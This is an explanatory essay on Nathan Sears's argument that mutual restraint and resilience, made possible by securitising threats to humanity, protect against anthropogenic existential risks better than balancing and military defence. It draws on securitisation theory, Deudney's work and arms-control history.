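# Mutual restraint as protection against existential threats to humanity, and how macrosecuritisation makes it possible

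## Existential threats and the making of security issues

Mutual restraint is a security strategy in which each party limits its own dangerous capabilities or activities on condition that the others do the same. Arms control treaties are its best-known form. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, argued that mutual restraint and resilience (the capacity to withstand and recover from a catastrophe) are suited to dangers to humanity's survival, unlike the usual methods of states, such as armament, alliance and preparation for war. To explain when states might restrain themselves, he used securitisation theory, which deals with how a society comes to treat an issue as a matter of survival.

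The work starts from the puzzle that states put survival above almost everything else and spend heavily on it, yet do little about dangers that could kill everyone. They also neglect some of these dangers more than others. According to Sears's doctoral thesis, as restated in *Nathan Sears* (Belfield 2023), the great powers agreed that biological weapons, nuclear winter (the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause) and the spread of nuclear weapons were existential threats and called for extraordinary action. They reached no such agreement on the international control of atomic energy, climate change, a ban on nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence or the loss of biodiversity.

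Nuclear weapons are on both sides of that list, so the size of the physical danger cannot fully explain it. Sears looked for the rest of the explanation in how governments understood each issue. Self-interest also fits the list, since a nuclear power loses little by stopping other countries from getting the bomb but would lose a great deal by giving up its own.

Sears defended the thesis at the University of Toronto in October 2022 and died in March 2023. *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears* (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023) lists his earlier publications, including a 2020 article proposing a new framework for security policy and a 2021 article on international politics in an age of existential threats. The thesis added a theory of why the great powers so often fail to agree that humanity is in danger.

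Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, defined an anthropogenic existential threat as one that arises from human agency and could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation to human extinction. Belfield gives nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and artificial general intelligence as examples. The definition excludes asteroids, which suits this argument because mutual restraint can only address threats that arise from human actions. The word "could" sets no minimum probability, but climate change belongs on the list only for those who think there is a real chance, however small, that it will cause a collapse.

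The better-known term "existential risk" is defined differently. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A collapse from which people recovered after three centuries would meet Sears's test but probably not Bostrom's. The difference may be small in practice. Lewis-Jones, in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival*, cites research by Seth Baum and colleagues suggesting that survivors of a major nuclear war might never rebuild industry.

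### How an issue becomes a security issue

*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that applies Sears's work to artificial intelligence, gives a toy example. Country A builds a coal power plant near its border with country B, and the smoke kills an average of ten of B's citizens a year. If B bombed the plant, most people would think its government had gone mad. If A instead fired a missile across the border and killed five people, B would seriously consider bombing the launch site, even though the plant kills twice as many people in an average year.

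The missile example only has to show that the number of deaths does not settle what governments and publics treat as a matter of security. It does so even though, as someone might fairly object, the missile is deliberate and more may follow. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) offers a real case by comparing road accidents with terrorism. Road accidents kill far more people each year, and societies accept them as a fact of life. Since September 2001, governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and several wars.

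In a 1998 book, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, members of what became known as the Copenhagen School, set out a general account of this process, which they called securitisation. In outline, somebody with authority, usually a minister, a government or a military leader, declares that something, called the referent object, is in mortal danger. The referent object is often the state, but it can also be an economy, a religious community or an ecosystem. The speaker then demands extraordinary measures that the ordinary rules of politics would not allow. An audience, which may be the public, a parliament or a circle of officials, has to accept both the danger and the need for the measures. If it refuses, there has been only what Critical Legal Thinking, following the 1998 book, calls a "securitizing move", and the issue stays in ordinary politics.

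France's response to the Paris attacks of November 2015 shows all the parts of securitisation together. President François Hollande declared that France was at war and presented the Islamic State group as an enemy that had attacked the country because of its liberty. France immediately imposed border controls and a state of emergency, and in the following months it stepped up its air strikes in Syria. E-IR's textbook chapter *Securitisation Theory* classes this as a successful securitisation. It adds that such speeches tend to describe a point of no return, after which no other problem will matter, and to offer a way out, which is often military.

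Calling something a security problem has such force because it implies a point of no return. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver argues that a threat to a state's existence as a sovereign unit must come before all other issues, because no other issue matters if the state falls. He therefore treats calling something a security problem as a speech act, an utterance that does something by being spoken, as a promise does. By speaking this way, an official claims a special right to use whatever means will block the threat. Sears's argument depends on the priority given to existential threats. If the great powers are to hold back from weapons that would give them an advantage, they must put the danger to humanity ahead of their rivalry, as a state would put an invasion ahead of its school budget.

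Securitisation theory does not imply that the dangers are imaginary. E-IR makes this explicit for the Islamic State group, whose existence and attacks nobody in the field disputes, and *Against Aschenbrenner* grants that material facts make some dangers easier to securitise than others. Some scholars want the theory to also judge whether a threat is real. Lewis-Jones draws on Rita Floyd, who argues that securitisation can be morally permissible only where the threat is real. Sears assumed that the threats are real and asked why warnings about them so often fail.

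The founders of securitisation theory mostly distrusted securitisation. Wæver warned that those in power can use it for self-serving ends, and that the state and its elites always have the last word on what counts as a threat. He generally preferred desecuritisation, the return of an issue to normal politics. Sears adopted the same account of how securitisation works but wanted more of it for existential threats to humanity. Hobson and Corry point out that this assumes the logic of security stays the same when the thing being protected is a species rather than a state, which they doubt.

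### Securitisation above the level of the state

In the 1990s Wæver maintained that "the concept of security refers to the state", and that no literature, philosophy or tradition of security existed in any other terms. On this view, the phrases "individual security" and "global security" took their meaning from national security, which made it difficult to speak of the security of humanity at all.

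Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, took a looser position but still held that most securitisation happens at what they called the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups deal with one another. They argued that such groups can easily present each other as threats, and that it is hard to find an audience at the level of the individual or of the whole international system. A president can warn a nation that already thinks of itself as one about a neighbour's army and ask its parliament for money, but a scientist who warns of a danger to humanity has no comparable body to persuade. Lewis-Jones adds that even if the warning were accepted, no authority above states could act on it.

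But Buzan and Wæver also thought that their school had overlooked much between the middle level and the top. They introduced the term macrosecuritisation for securitisation on a scale larger than a single state. In a passage Lewis-Jones quotes, they describe it as an attempt at an overarching account of danger that relates and organises many smaller securitisations and may absorb them. The Cold War is the standard case. Once the US government saw communism as the overarching threat, it saw a war in Vietnam as part of the defence of the West.

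The Cold War and the war on terror each united one camp against another. Their referent objects were large, a bloc or a civilisation, but the threat was still a group of people, and having a human enemy makes securitisation easier, as it does between states. A macrosecuritisation on behalf of all humanity has no such enemy, because everyone belongs to the group under protection. The threat is instead a weapon, a pathogen or the warming atmosphere. *Emergency measures*, an article on terrorism and climate change as security concerns, suggests that the lack of an enemy may matter a great deal. The two problems had much in common, including the uncertainty of the threat, and governments proposed to manage both through precaution and prevention. Terrorism still took priority, which the article describes as difficult to justify even in the early 2000s. The comparison does not show that having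 an enemy was the cause, since terrorist attacks are also more sudden and visible than warming.

National securitisation and humanity securitisation can sound alike. Hollande told the French that the Islamic State group "threatens the whole world", and both sides in the Cold War held doctrines that promised a better life to everyone. *Against Aschenbrenner* observes that universal creeds such as liberalism and communism tend in practice to look like the defence of a nation. A speaker's mention of humanity is therefore poor evidence of humanity securitisation, and what the speaker names as the threat is a better guide. Speech that names a rival belongs with national securitisation, in which the nation needs protection from an enemy, while speech that names the danger itself is humanity securitisation.

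Both accounts can apply to the same object. Lewis-Jones describes the two as competitors in the case of nuclear arms. Under deterrence (protection by threatening an attacker with unacceptable harm), the rival is the threat and the bomb is the protection, while under a securitisation of humanity, the bomb is the threat. A government can hardly prioritise both accounts.

So far, security claims made on behalf of the nation have usually prevailed over those made on behalf of humanity. In the same 2009 article, in a passage Lewis-Jones also quotes, Buzan and Wæver noted that people had tried to make all of humankind the referent object, during the Cold War through the fear of nuclear annihilation and later through fears for the environment. They concluded that the level of the whole system "has rarely been able to compete with the middle-scale", though they allowed that this might change with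 international circumstances. Sears looked for exceptions to this pattern.

The search concentrated on the great powers. According to Belfield, Sears found in a separate paper that the United States, Russia and China are the states with the material capacity to destroy humanity. Smaller states can also act on humanity's behalf. Lewis-Jones cites Mexico's part in the 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. However, that treaty left the large arsenals in place, and a danger that three governments can create remains until all three agree to limit it. For such dangers, the great powers have to be both the speakers and the audience.

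### Existential security beside national and human security

Sears called the policy that would follow from taking humanity as the referent object "existential security", and set it against two older frameworks. National security is the familiar one. Human security came to prominence with a report of the United Nations Development Programme in 1994. As *Counter-radicalization policies and policing in education* recounts, a team under the Pakistani development theorist Mahbub ul Haq prepared the analysis, and those who took up the idea held that security should be about human beings before states. *Human security as biosecurity* sums up its content as freedom from want and freedom from fear. The main differences are these:

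| | National security | Human security | Existential security |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | The state and its sovereignty | Individuals and their welfare | Humankind, over many generations |
| From what | Rival states and other challenges to sovereignty | Want and fear, including hunger, disease and violence | Dangers of human origin that could end civilisation or the species |
| Who protects it | Sovereign states | States, but not states alone | States and global political institutions |
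| By what means | Military force, defence and the balance of power | Human rights, public health and economic welfare | Mutual restraint and resilience, drawing on a wide range of capabilities |

Sears found serious limitations in both of the older frameworks and thought that applying the national one could make existential threats worse. For example, a government that regards a rival's new weapon as the threat has a reason to build the same weapon, and the rival then has a reason to build more. Each step can be justified as national defence, but together they increase the number of weapons that could kill everyone.

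Human security has a different problem. Wæver had complained that earlier proposals of this type, by basing security on the needs of individuals, turned everything that can hurt a person into a potential security problem. Extinction would then be one entry on a long list, alongside unemployment and poor housing, and nothing in the concept would give it priority.

Existential security is quite conservative in one respect, because Sears kept states among the chief providers of protection, alongside global institutions. Lewis-Jones more radically suggests that the nuclear danger may call for a world government with a monopoly of nuclear force. If states remain in charge, restraint has to come from governments that still put their own countries first.

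That might not be fatal, because the interests of the nation and of humanity overlap. Belfield credits Sears with seeing that national survival requires the survival of humanity, and Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security*, argues that a state which neglects existential security undermines the purpose of national security. But one could object that if extinction is bad for the nation, a clear-sighted national security policy should lead to restraint anyway, so appealing to humanity adds nothing. Sears would have to answer that the choice of referent object changes what governments do even when the facts are the same, because a government focused on protecting the nation tries to outmatch a rival, whereas one focused on protecting humanity tries to limit a danger. Whether governments behave this way has to be checked against the historical record.

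The claim is that states can adopt mutual restraint against a danger once the great powers accept that it threatens all of humanity and matters more than their rivalry.

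## Balance of power and military defence

Sears based his case against states' usual security methods on the work of Daniel Deudney, an American political theorist who has written about nuclear weapons since the early 1980s.

Deudney's central concept is the mode of protection. In Theory Talks' *Theory Talk #60*, an interview about his work, he defines it as a distinct and recurring security practice, together with the political structures that go with it. Realists, who see world politics as a contest among states for power and safety, recommend one mode for all times and places, which is to gather, mobilise and use the means of violence. Deudney argues that this works only where violence is scarce and slow. An eighteenth-century army needed weeks to march into a neighbouring country and could wreck only what it reached, so the defender had time to assemble troops and could lose a province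 without losing everything. Ballistic missiles can reach any country in under an hour, and a large arsenal has enough warheads to destroy all of a country's main cities.

Deudney calls the underlying theory historical security materialism. It is modelled on Marx's view that the technology of production shapes a society's politics, but gives that role to the technology of destruction, along with geography. The United States shows how the two combine. In *War and International Politics*, the realist scholar Mearsheimer (2025) calls it the most secure great power in history, partly because oceans separate it from the others. The oceans hardly protect it from missiles, though they are a serious obstacle to armies.

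The most important factor in this theory is how easily states can hurt one another, which Deudney calls violence interdependence. He grades it as absent, weak, strong or intense. States can tolerate anarchy, the absence of any authority above them, while violence interdependence is weak or even strong. Once it becomes intense, he argues, anarchy is incompatible with security. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, illustrates the change with the realists' picture of states as billiard balls. Nuclear weapons, he writes, have turned the balls into eggs, and extra weight does not protect an egg in a collision as it does a billiard ball.

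The theory concerns what can keep people safe, which may differ from what governments do. A state can keep a mode of protection long after technology has made it useless. New weapons alone therefore cannot explain when states turn to restraint, and Sears needed securitisation theory to explain it.

In his 2021 article *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, Sears extended Deudney's theory from nuclear weapons to the growing range of man-made dangers to humanity. He described a "contradiction", another term from Marx, between the means of destruction people now have and the means by which they try to stay safe. A contradiction in this sense is a mismatch between old arrangements and new conditions. The old arrangements for staying safe include war, military force, the balance of power, the nation-state, international anarchy and the doctrine that each state must look after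 itself. Sears traced the contradiction to what he called survival interdependence, meaning that in the face of these threats no nation's survival is separate from humanity's.

An army is useless against climate change because nobody is attacking. The speed and abundance of weapons cannot explain this, since climate change is slow and involves no violence. The argument can therefore cover climate change and accidents as well as nuclear war only if it rests on where a danger comes from and whom it harms.

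### How balancing and defence protect

Mearsheimer gives the standard realist account of why states balance. No world government will rescue a state under attack, and its leaders cannot be sure what other states intend, let alone what they will intend later. In 1945 the United States was allied with China against Japan, and within five years the relationships had reversed. States therefore build up forces in peacetime and join alliances against especially dangerous opponents, as the Soviet Union and the United States did in the Second World War. A would-be attacker that faces equal strength has less hope of winning, and if it attacks anyway, the defender can fight back.

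A balancing state need not try to dominate the world or even keep large forces abroad. Defense Priorities (2024), a Washington think tank, discusses the balance of power in its case for a "grand strategy of restraint", under which the United States would cut back its overseas commitments. This differs from mutual restraint because it is a policy for one country, on the ground that the country is already safe, and it does not require rivals to limit themselves in return.

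Military defence deals with the attack itself. A defender can repel an invading force, deny it what it came for (by fortifying a port, say) or disarm it by destroying its weapons before it uses them. Some strategists apply the same thinking to nuclear weapons. Deudney calls them the "repair" school, because they think better strategy and forces can deal with the nuclear problem without any change in world order. They see the bomb as one more weapon, and expect new inventions to counter or surpass it as inventions have countered earlier weapons. Deudney judges that this approach has influenced the policies of nuclear states more than its competitors have.

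All these methods require an enemy that the defender can identify. The defender must also be able to survive while the enemy loses, as the Allies did when Germany and Japan collapsed in 1945, and the harm must be something force can stop, such as a column of tanks or a fleet of bombers. Alliances protect more states, but they have the same requirements and still exclude the adversary. Lewis-Jones, using a distinction from the political theorist Thomas Doyle, describes NATO as offering its members security "against" adversaries instead of security "with" them.

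### Why they fall short against existential threats

Sears's case against relying on these methods can take the form of a short argument:

1. To protect something from a danger, a method must remove the source of the danger or ward it off.
2. Balancing and military defence do this by weakening or repelling a rival.
3. The source of an existential threat is often an activity that the defender also carries on, and the harm reaches everyone.
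4. Balancing and defence therefore leave the source in place, and rivalry can enlarge it.

The opening premise is too strong if it is meant to cover every kind of protection. Stored grain protects a city from famine without removing or warding off the drought. This kind of protection is resilience, which Sears also wanted. The premise does hold for prevention, which matters more here than in ordinary disasters because humanity cannot recover from extinction.

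Nuclear war provides the best evidence that the harm reaches everyone. A nuclear power's own people would be among the victims even if it launched a surprise attack that burned its rival's cities and destroyed all its weapons on the ground, a complete success by the standards of military defence. In the 1980s, atmospheric scientists calculated that a nuclear winter would chill the interiors of the continents for at least several years and devastate food production. Earlier work had shown that nuclear explosions and the fires they start could also strip away much of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet radiation. Deudney calls this "self-assured destruction" because, unlike mutual assured destruction, it needs no retaliation by the enemy. An attack confined to remote missile silos would do less of this damage because it would produce less smoke.

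The US military had paid for much of the earth science behind these findings because it wanted to track fallout and learn how to operate in the upper atmosphere and the oceans. The scientists it funded found that starting a general war would be close to suicide, a danger that better weapons could not remove.

The word "often" in the third premise also allows for exceptions. If only one state ran a dangerous programme, the source of the threat would lie wholly with that state, and its rivals could remove it by destroying the programme by force. The argument is strongest where several powers do the same dangerous thing, such as keeping large nuclear arsenals or burning fossil fuels. A state that defeated every other emitter of carbon dioxide in war would still emit it from its own power stations.

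The further claim that rivalry can increase the danger does not follow from the premises. It depends on the spiral of arming and counter-arming that the political scientist John Herz called the security dilemma. Such a spiral led the United States and the Soviet Union to build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons during the Cold War, which Deudney estimates were equivalent to several tonnes of TNT for every person on Earth. He adds that advances in military technology kept both sides on an "escalator" that neither could leave or really control.

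Rivalry also creates occasions for using the weapons. Lewis-Jones cites a 2024 wargame, run by teams from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Three of its 15 rounds ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. Wargames are a poor guide to probabilities, so this result should not be read as a forecast, but it shows how defending one island, by ordinary military means and for ordinary reasons, could endanger a large part of the world.

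### An invading army and two pathogens

Balancing and defence work against an invading army because the defender knows who the enemy is and can survive the enemy's defeat. If its troops and allies halt the invasion, they have stopped the source of the harm. Sears's argument gives a country in this position no reason to do anything else.

If a deadly and highly contagious pathogen escaped from a state's own laboratory, there would be no attacker, and more tanks and allies would not have made the accident less likely. Soldiers might slow the disease by guarding quarantine lines or closing the border, but this would be public health work. Making laboratories safer or giving up the most dangerous experiments would address the source. If the state had been doing the experiments because it feared a rival's biological weapons, its effort to keep up would have caused the danger.

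Unlike a state that gives up its army, a state that makes its laboratories safer gains something even if no other state follows, because it reduces the risk of its own accidents. But it is still exposed to accidents in a rival's laboratories, and to prevent those it needs the rival to take precautions too.

If an enemy releases the same pathogen on purpose, defence is useful again. Intelligence officers might discover the plan, and a raid might destroy the stock before anyone used it, although a badly planned raid could also release it. Detectors, protective masks and vaccines could stop the attack from achieving its aim. An attacker might also secretly vaccinate its own population beforehand. In that case the harm would not reach everyone, one side could survive without the other, and the pathogen would be much more like an ordinary weapon, which states have the usual reasons to defend themselves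 against.

But even here, military strength protects less than it would against an army. Once a contagious disease is spreading, defeating the country that released it does not stop the infections. The defender may not know whom to blame, because an outbreak can look natural. Defensive research can also add to the danger, since developing a vaccine may require a laboratory to keep and study the pathogen, and a rival may mistake that laboratory for a weapons plant.

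The attacker might also be a cult or a terrorist group. Deudney discusses this possibility for nuclear weapons and concludes that states should cooperate in policing and intelligence. They would still need force to arrest the plotters, but balancing has almost no part in this work, and rivalry between governments makes it harder for them to share intelligence.

Traditional methods fail against accidents and against the side effects of activities that many states carry on. They can still prevent or reduce the harm from a deliberate attack, though they may create new risks in doing so. The claim that they fail against existential threats is therefore too broad.

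### The realist reply

A realist can accept nearly all of this and still advise every state to keep balancing. In Mearsheimer's account, survival is the main goal of great powers, and under anarchy each must secure its own. Even if an attack is unlikely, leaders can worry about it constantly because the consequences would be so terrible. A state that stopped arming to make humanity safer would be risking its existence by relying on the good behaviour of rivals whose intentions it cannot know.

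The reply is consistent with the claims that the source of an existential threat may lie partly at home and that the harm would reach everyone. It concerns the opening premise, that protection must remove or ward off the source of danger. A state faces more than one danger at a time, so balancing may ward off a rival even if it leaves the threat to humanity in place. A method's failure against one danger is no reason to abandon it if it is the only protection against another.

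Mearsheimer counts a state as surviving only if it keeps its territory, population and resources and can still determine its own political fate. By this definition, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany did not survive 1945, though most Japanese and Germans did. A policy that treats such a defeat as equal to human extinction could accept a small risk to everyone's life to avoid a larger risk of foreign rule. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, questions treating survival as a self-evident goal and points out that in the nuclear age it has come to depend on the threat of total annihilation.

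Suppose, using invented numbers, that two rivals are building weapons and that their programmes together create a 1 per cent chance per decade of a war that kills everyone. Each state also runs a 2 per cent risk of conquest. If one of them stops alone, the risk of extinction falls to 0.5 per cent, but its own risk of conquest rises to 20 per cent. Because the risk of conquest rises by 18 percentage points while the risk of extinction falls by only half a point, stopping alone makes sense only for a government that regards extinction as more than 36 times as bad as conquest.

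A government that counts only its own citizens' lives might not accept that much risk of conquest to reduce the risk of extinction. One that counts all of humanity is more likely to, because extinction would also kill the billions of people who live elsewhere. This partly answers the objection that an appeal to humanity adds nothing to clear-sighted national security, since two governments that agree on every probability could still choose differently depending on whose lives they count. But few leaders would accept a 20 per cent chance of conquest on those grounds, and a theory that required them to would be of little use.

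According to Deudney, Hans Morgenthau, a founder of modern realism, thought that the nuclear age required a world state, but that no such state was possible until people felt a loyalty to the world comparable to nationalism. On this view, balancing is inadequate, but nothing better is available until that loyalty develops.

Realists leave some room for cooperation. Mearsheimer notes that the great powers work together when their interests are similar and doing so does not undermine their security, as the superpowers did to curb the spread of nuclear weapons during the Cold War, even as they competed for power. He also warns that limited wars tend to escalate, and considers it essential in the nuclear age to keep any great-power war from becoming total. Realists therefore have reason to want the shared danger reduced in the national interest, provided that no state has to make itself weaker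 than its rivals.

In the example, both states would be better off if both stopped. The risk of extinction from their programmes would fall to zero, and the risk of conquest could remain at 2 per cent if their forces stayed evenly matched. Even governments that cared only about their own nations would be better off, as long as each could tell that the other had stopped.

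## Mutual restraint as a way of protecting

The two states in that example would be practising mutual restraint if each stopped its programme on condition that the other did too. The parties to such an agreement may limit things, such as warheads, or activities, such as testing weapons or burning coal. Each limits only its own, and may resume if the others break the agreement. The parties that matter are the states that have a dangerous capability or could soon acquire it. If Norway and Portugal agreed to do without long-range missiles, they would meet the definition but protect nobody, because neither is a source of the danger.

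A limit lowers the danger directly by reducing the amount of whatever could cause the harm. It also gives each party less reason to fear the others, and so less reason to build more. How much their fear falls depends on what they know about each other. If a state secretly dismantles a missile, the missile can no longer kill anyone, but a rival that thinks it still exists will keep arming.

Mutual restraint protects against accident and misjudgement as well as attack, because each party limits its own weapons. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. Keeping fewer armed bombers in the air would have made such an accident less likely. Deudney cites such accidents as one reason to think nuclear explosions are more likely than people once supposed. Another is the evidence that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came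 much closer to nuclear use than historians had realised.

### The forms it takes

Most arms control treaties combine several kinds of limit, which work in different ways.

Under Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states agree not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. Such restraint keeps a capability from coming into existence. States give up the least when they agree early, before anyone has built an industry or a military command around the weapon. Test bans can have a similar effect later, because generals hesitate to rely on an untested weapon. Deudney considers test bans among the most effective arms control measures, and would like restraint to begin even earlier, in the steps between scientific discovery and deployment.

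A cap lets states keep a capability but stops its growth. The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 and which expired in February 2026, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. While both sides kept to that limit, neither had to build up its arsenal to match the largest force the other might have in ten years. But a cap can end an arms race and still leave a catastrophe possible. Lewis-Jones cites research suggesting that even a regional nuclear war could kill as many people as the Second World War and significantly change the climate. Regional nuclear powers have far fewer weapons than New START allowed.

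The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700. Elimination removes the source of the danger, at least within the class of weapons it covers. It is also easier to verify than a cap, because a single missile proves a violation and inspectors don't have to work out whether a country has exceeded its limit. However, the INF Treaty let both sides keep the nuclear warheads from the missiles they destroyed. Deudney points out that this was typical of the main US-Soviet agreements, which limited the missiles and aircraft that carry nuclear weapons much more than the weapons themselves. He interprets the agreements as attempts to control the speed and reach of nuclear war, and thinks a ban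 on all ballistic missiles deserves more attention.

States that want to keep using a dangerous material can place it under shared control. The 1957 treaty that created Euratom, the European atomic energy community, makes the fissile material in its members' civil nuclear industries the property of the community. This is a mild form of shared control, because companies may still use the material and the rule exempts material for military purposes. The Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed a stricter form for the whole world, under which no government could make a bomb without first seizing the material from an international authority, which everyone would notice.

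States usually open a capability to inspection so that others can check compliance with some other limit, but openness can also be a restraint in itself. Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allows the governments that decide the continent's affairs to send observers to any station at any time. A state that accepts such visits gives up secrecy, and with it much of its chance to surprise the others. Deudney wants to apply the same model on the Moon and Mars, and to revive a proposal for open laboratories that the physicist Niels Bohr made early in the nuclear age. States would publish the results of their weapons tests or, better, conduct tests only in cooperation with all the others. Deudney admits that this is radical compared with current practice.

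### What mutual restraint is not

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them around 1990 without asking any other country to do the same. Such unilateral restraint reduces the danger a state poses but gives it no assurance about what other states will do. The line between unilateral and mutual restraint is sometimes unclear. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and invited the Soviet Union to follow. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts about a week later. Bush had not made his cuts conditional and neither side could inspect the other's, but each now had a reason to keep its word for as long as the other did. Their restraint had become mutual, though it was informal and rather fragile.

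Victors can also impose limits. The Treaty of Versailles restricted the German army to 100,000 men after the First World War, while the victors accepted no comparable limit. Germany evaded the treaty, partly by training in secret in the Soviet Union. Imposed disarmament lasts only as long as somebody is willing and able to enforce it, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that no one can force today's nuclear states to give up their arsenals. It adds that their leaders expect political ruin if they disarm alone. That seems to leave restraint by agreement, but the Carnegie Endowment finds an aversion to that too, which it attributes partly to the reluctance of adversaries, both domestic and foreign, to compromise with each other.

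Mutual restraint also differs from a lull in rivalry. When two powers are on good terms, they may let their forces shrink because they see little use for them. This reduces the motive for war but binds neither side, so the forces can grow again when the quarrel returns. Restraint should hold when relations are bad, but whether it ever does is disputed. The strategist Colin Gray, whom Deudney quotes, held that arms control is "impossible when necessary, and unnecessary when possible". The record only partly supports him. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and limited their strategic forces in 1972, during the Vietnam War. But many of the later agreements collapsed as relations between Washington and Moscow worsened. Deudney blames states for failing to persist with measures that had worked. He may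 be right that the measures worked, but protection is weak if governments tend to abandon it just as the danger grows.

Sears pairs mutual restraint with resilience, which needs no agreement between countries. A government that builds spare power lines gains from them even if no other country does the same. Resilience complements restraint because it helps when restraint has failed, but the two can also conflict. If a nuclear power built shelters for its whole population, it would be more likely to recover from a war, but its rival might conclude that it was preparing to fight one.

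### Rivals who bind one another

Mutual restraint requires states to limit themselves without a higher authority to enforce the agreement. Deudney found a theory of how this could work in republican political thought, which has long dealt with how to control power without handing it to a ruler. Deudney's *Bounding Power* mainly argues that security means avoiding both anarchy and hierarchy, and that technological change has enlarged the area over which people have to do this. Anarchy leaves people exposed to their neighbours, while hierarchy, which is order through subordination, may protect them from their neighbours but leaves them exposed to the ruler.

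Deudney calls the alternative "negarchy". In a review of *Bounding Power*, Inoguchi (2008) explains it as a condition in which order comes mainly from mutual restraints. On this theory, security comes from restraints on violence. Some of these are material, such as a mountain range or the absence of advanced weapons, and people have to construct the others. Once missiles can cross the mountains, political institutions have to provide the restraint.

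Deudney's historical example, in *The Philadelphian system* (2009), is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. Under the Constitution, a state needed the consent of Congress to keep troops or warships in peacetime, and Congress depended on the states and their voters. Virginia and Massachusetts therefore had little need to arm against each other, and neither had to obey a king. The Union has obvious problems as a model for the great powers. The American states had recently fought a war on the same side and had much in common, unlike the United States and China. The period also ended with the secession of the southern states and a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people.

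For the nuclear age, Deudney proposes a union whose members would all give up deployed nuclear weapons. The union's own institutions could not have them either, and would hold only minimal means of violence. States would make parallel changes to their constitutions so that no leader acting alone could order the use of nuclear weapons. Anyone who broke the rules, including heads of state, would face criminal charges in courts with universal jurisdiction.

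The obvious alternative to this plan is a world state. Lewis-Jones describes a debate between Deudney and Campbell Craig, a scholar of international relations who believes that only a world state with a monopoly on all weapons of war can end the nuclear danger. Craig argues, partly in work with Jan Ruzicka, that if the instability of anarchy undermines every other attempt to prevent nuclear war, the remedy is to end anarchy. Deudney reasons that all states want to survive, whatever their ideology, and are far more likely to agree to verified arms reductions than to give a world body decisive military power.

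Deudney's point about what states would accept seems stronger, since a government that distrusts a rival has little reason to trust a body that the rival might come to control. Deudney does less to answer Craig's point about whether the arrangement would last. Inoguchi also objects that *Bounding Power* does not explain how the world would reach such a union without a great deal of violence or a rigid hierarchy, both of which the theory is meant to avoid.

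### Security with an adversary

The Palme Commission reached a similar conclusion from the practice of Cold War diplomacy. This independent international commission on disarmament, led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme, published its report *Common Security* in 1982. According to *Policies for Common Security* (1985), a collection of conference papers from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the basic idea is that no country can make itself secure in the long run simply by deciding on its own forces, because its security also depends on how its potential adversaries respond.

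A government might move missiles closer to a border to discourage an invasion. Because those missiles could arrive sooner, the other side might put its own forces on higher alert, which would make a false alarm more dangerous to both. The Palme Commission feared that the security dilemma could lead to an "inadvertent" war in this way, so it advised governments to reassure their adversaries. *Common Security* (2007), an entry in a lexicon of security terms, quotes Palme's formula that states must achieve security "not against the adversary but with him".

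Several of the report's six principles amount to mutual restraint. All nations have a right to security, but none can achieve it through military superiority, so they need to reduce the number of their weapons and limit their quality. The report also warned against "linkages" between arms negotiations and other political events. A government should not, for instance, break off missile talks to punish its rival for a war elsewhere. The rule makes sense if the talks are meant to reduce a danger the two sides share, because that danger remains even when one of them behaves badly.

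Common security is broader than mutual restraint, since it includes a stronger United Nations and many other kinds of cooperation. It also starts from the security of nations, so a government could accept it without caring about humanity. If common security is right, concern for humanity may make restraint easier to reach, but it cannot be necessary.

The idea had some influence. According to the International Peace Bureau's *Common Security* (2022), the Soviet adviser Georgi Arbatov wrote in his memoirs that his work on the commission transformed his view of the world, and that he later influenced Gorbachev. Both may have exaggerated, since the International Peace Bureau campaigns for common security and Arbatov was describing his own importance. Still, the commission recommended a treaty to dismantle medium-range missiles in Europe, and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty five years later.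 The commission also recommended a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Europe, which has never been established.

After the Cold War, some American experts wanted to make reassurance the main principle of security and subordinate deterrence to it. Under the proposal described in Brookings' *Contending Presumptions*, states would follow common rules that kept their forces from assembling for a sudden attack, and would continuously show one another, in convincing detail, that they were complying. When someone argued for this at a meeting, Senator Sam Nunn remarked that it had human nature and all of history against it, and asked what it had going for it. *Contending Presumptions* replies that cooperation is also part of human nature and history, and that even an army at war depends on it. This does not fully answer Nunn's objection, because it is easier for soldiers to cooperate against an enemy than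 to cooperate with that enemy.

### Hard cases

To stop an asteroid on course for Earth, states would have to develop a spacecraft that could push it aside. NASA showed in 2022 that this can work when it changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a probe into it. Restraint might even hinder such a defence, because the 1963 test ban treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in outer space, and a nuclear explosive might be the only thing powerful enough to deflect a large asteroid discovered late. Restraint becomes relevant only once states can deflect asteroids, because the same spacecraft could in principle push one towards Earth. The great powers might therefore want to place such equipment under shared control.

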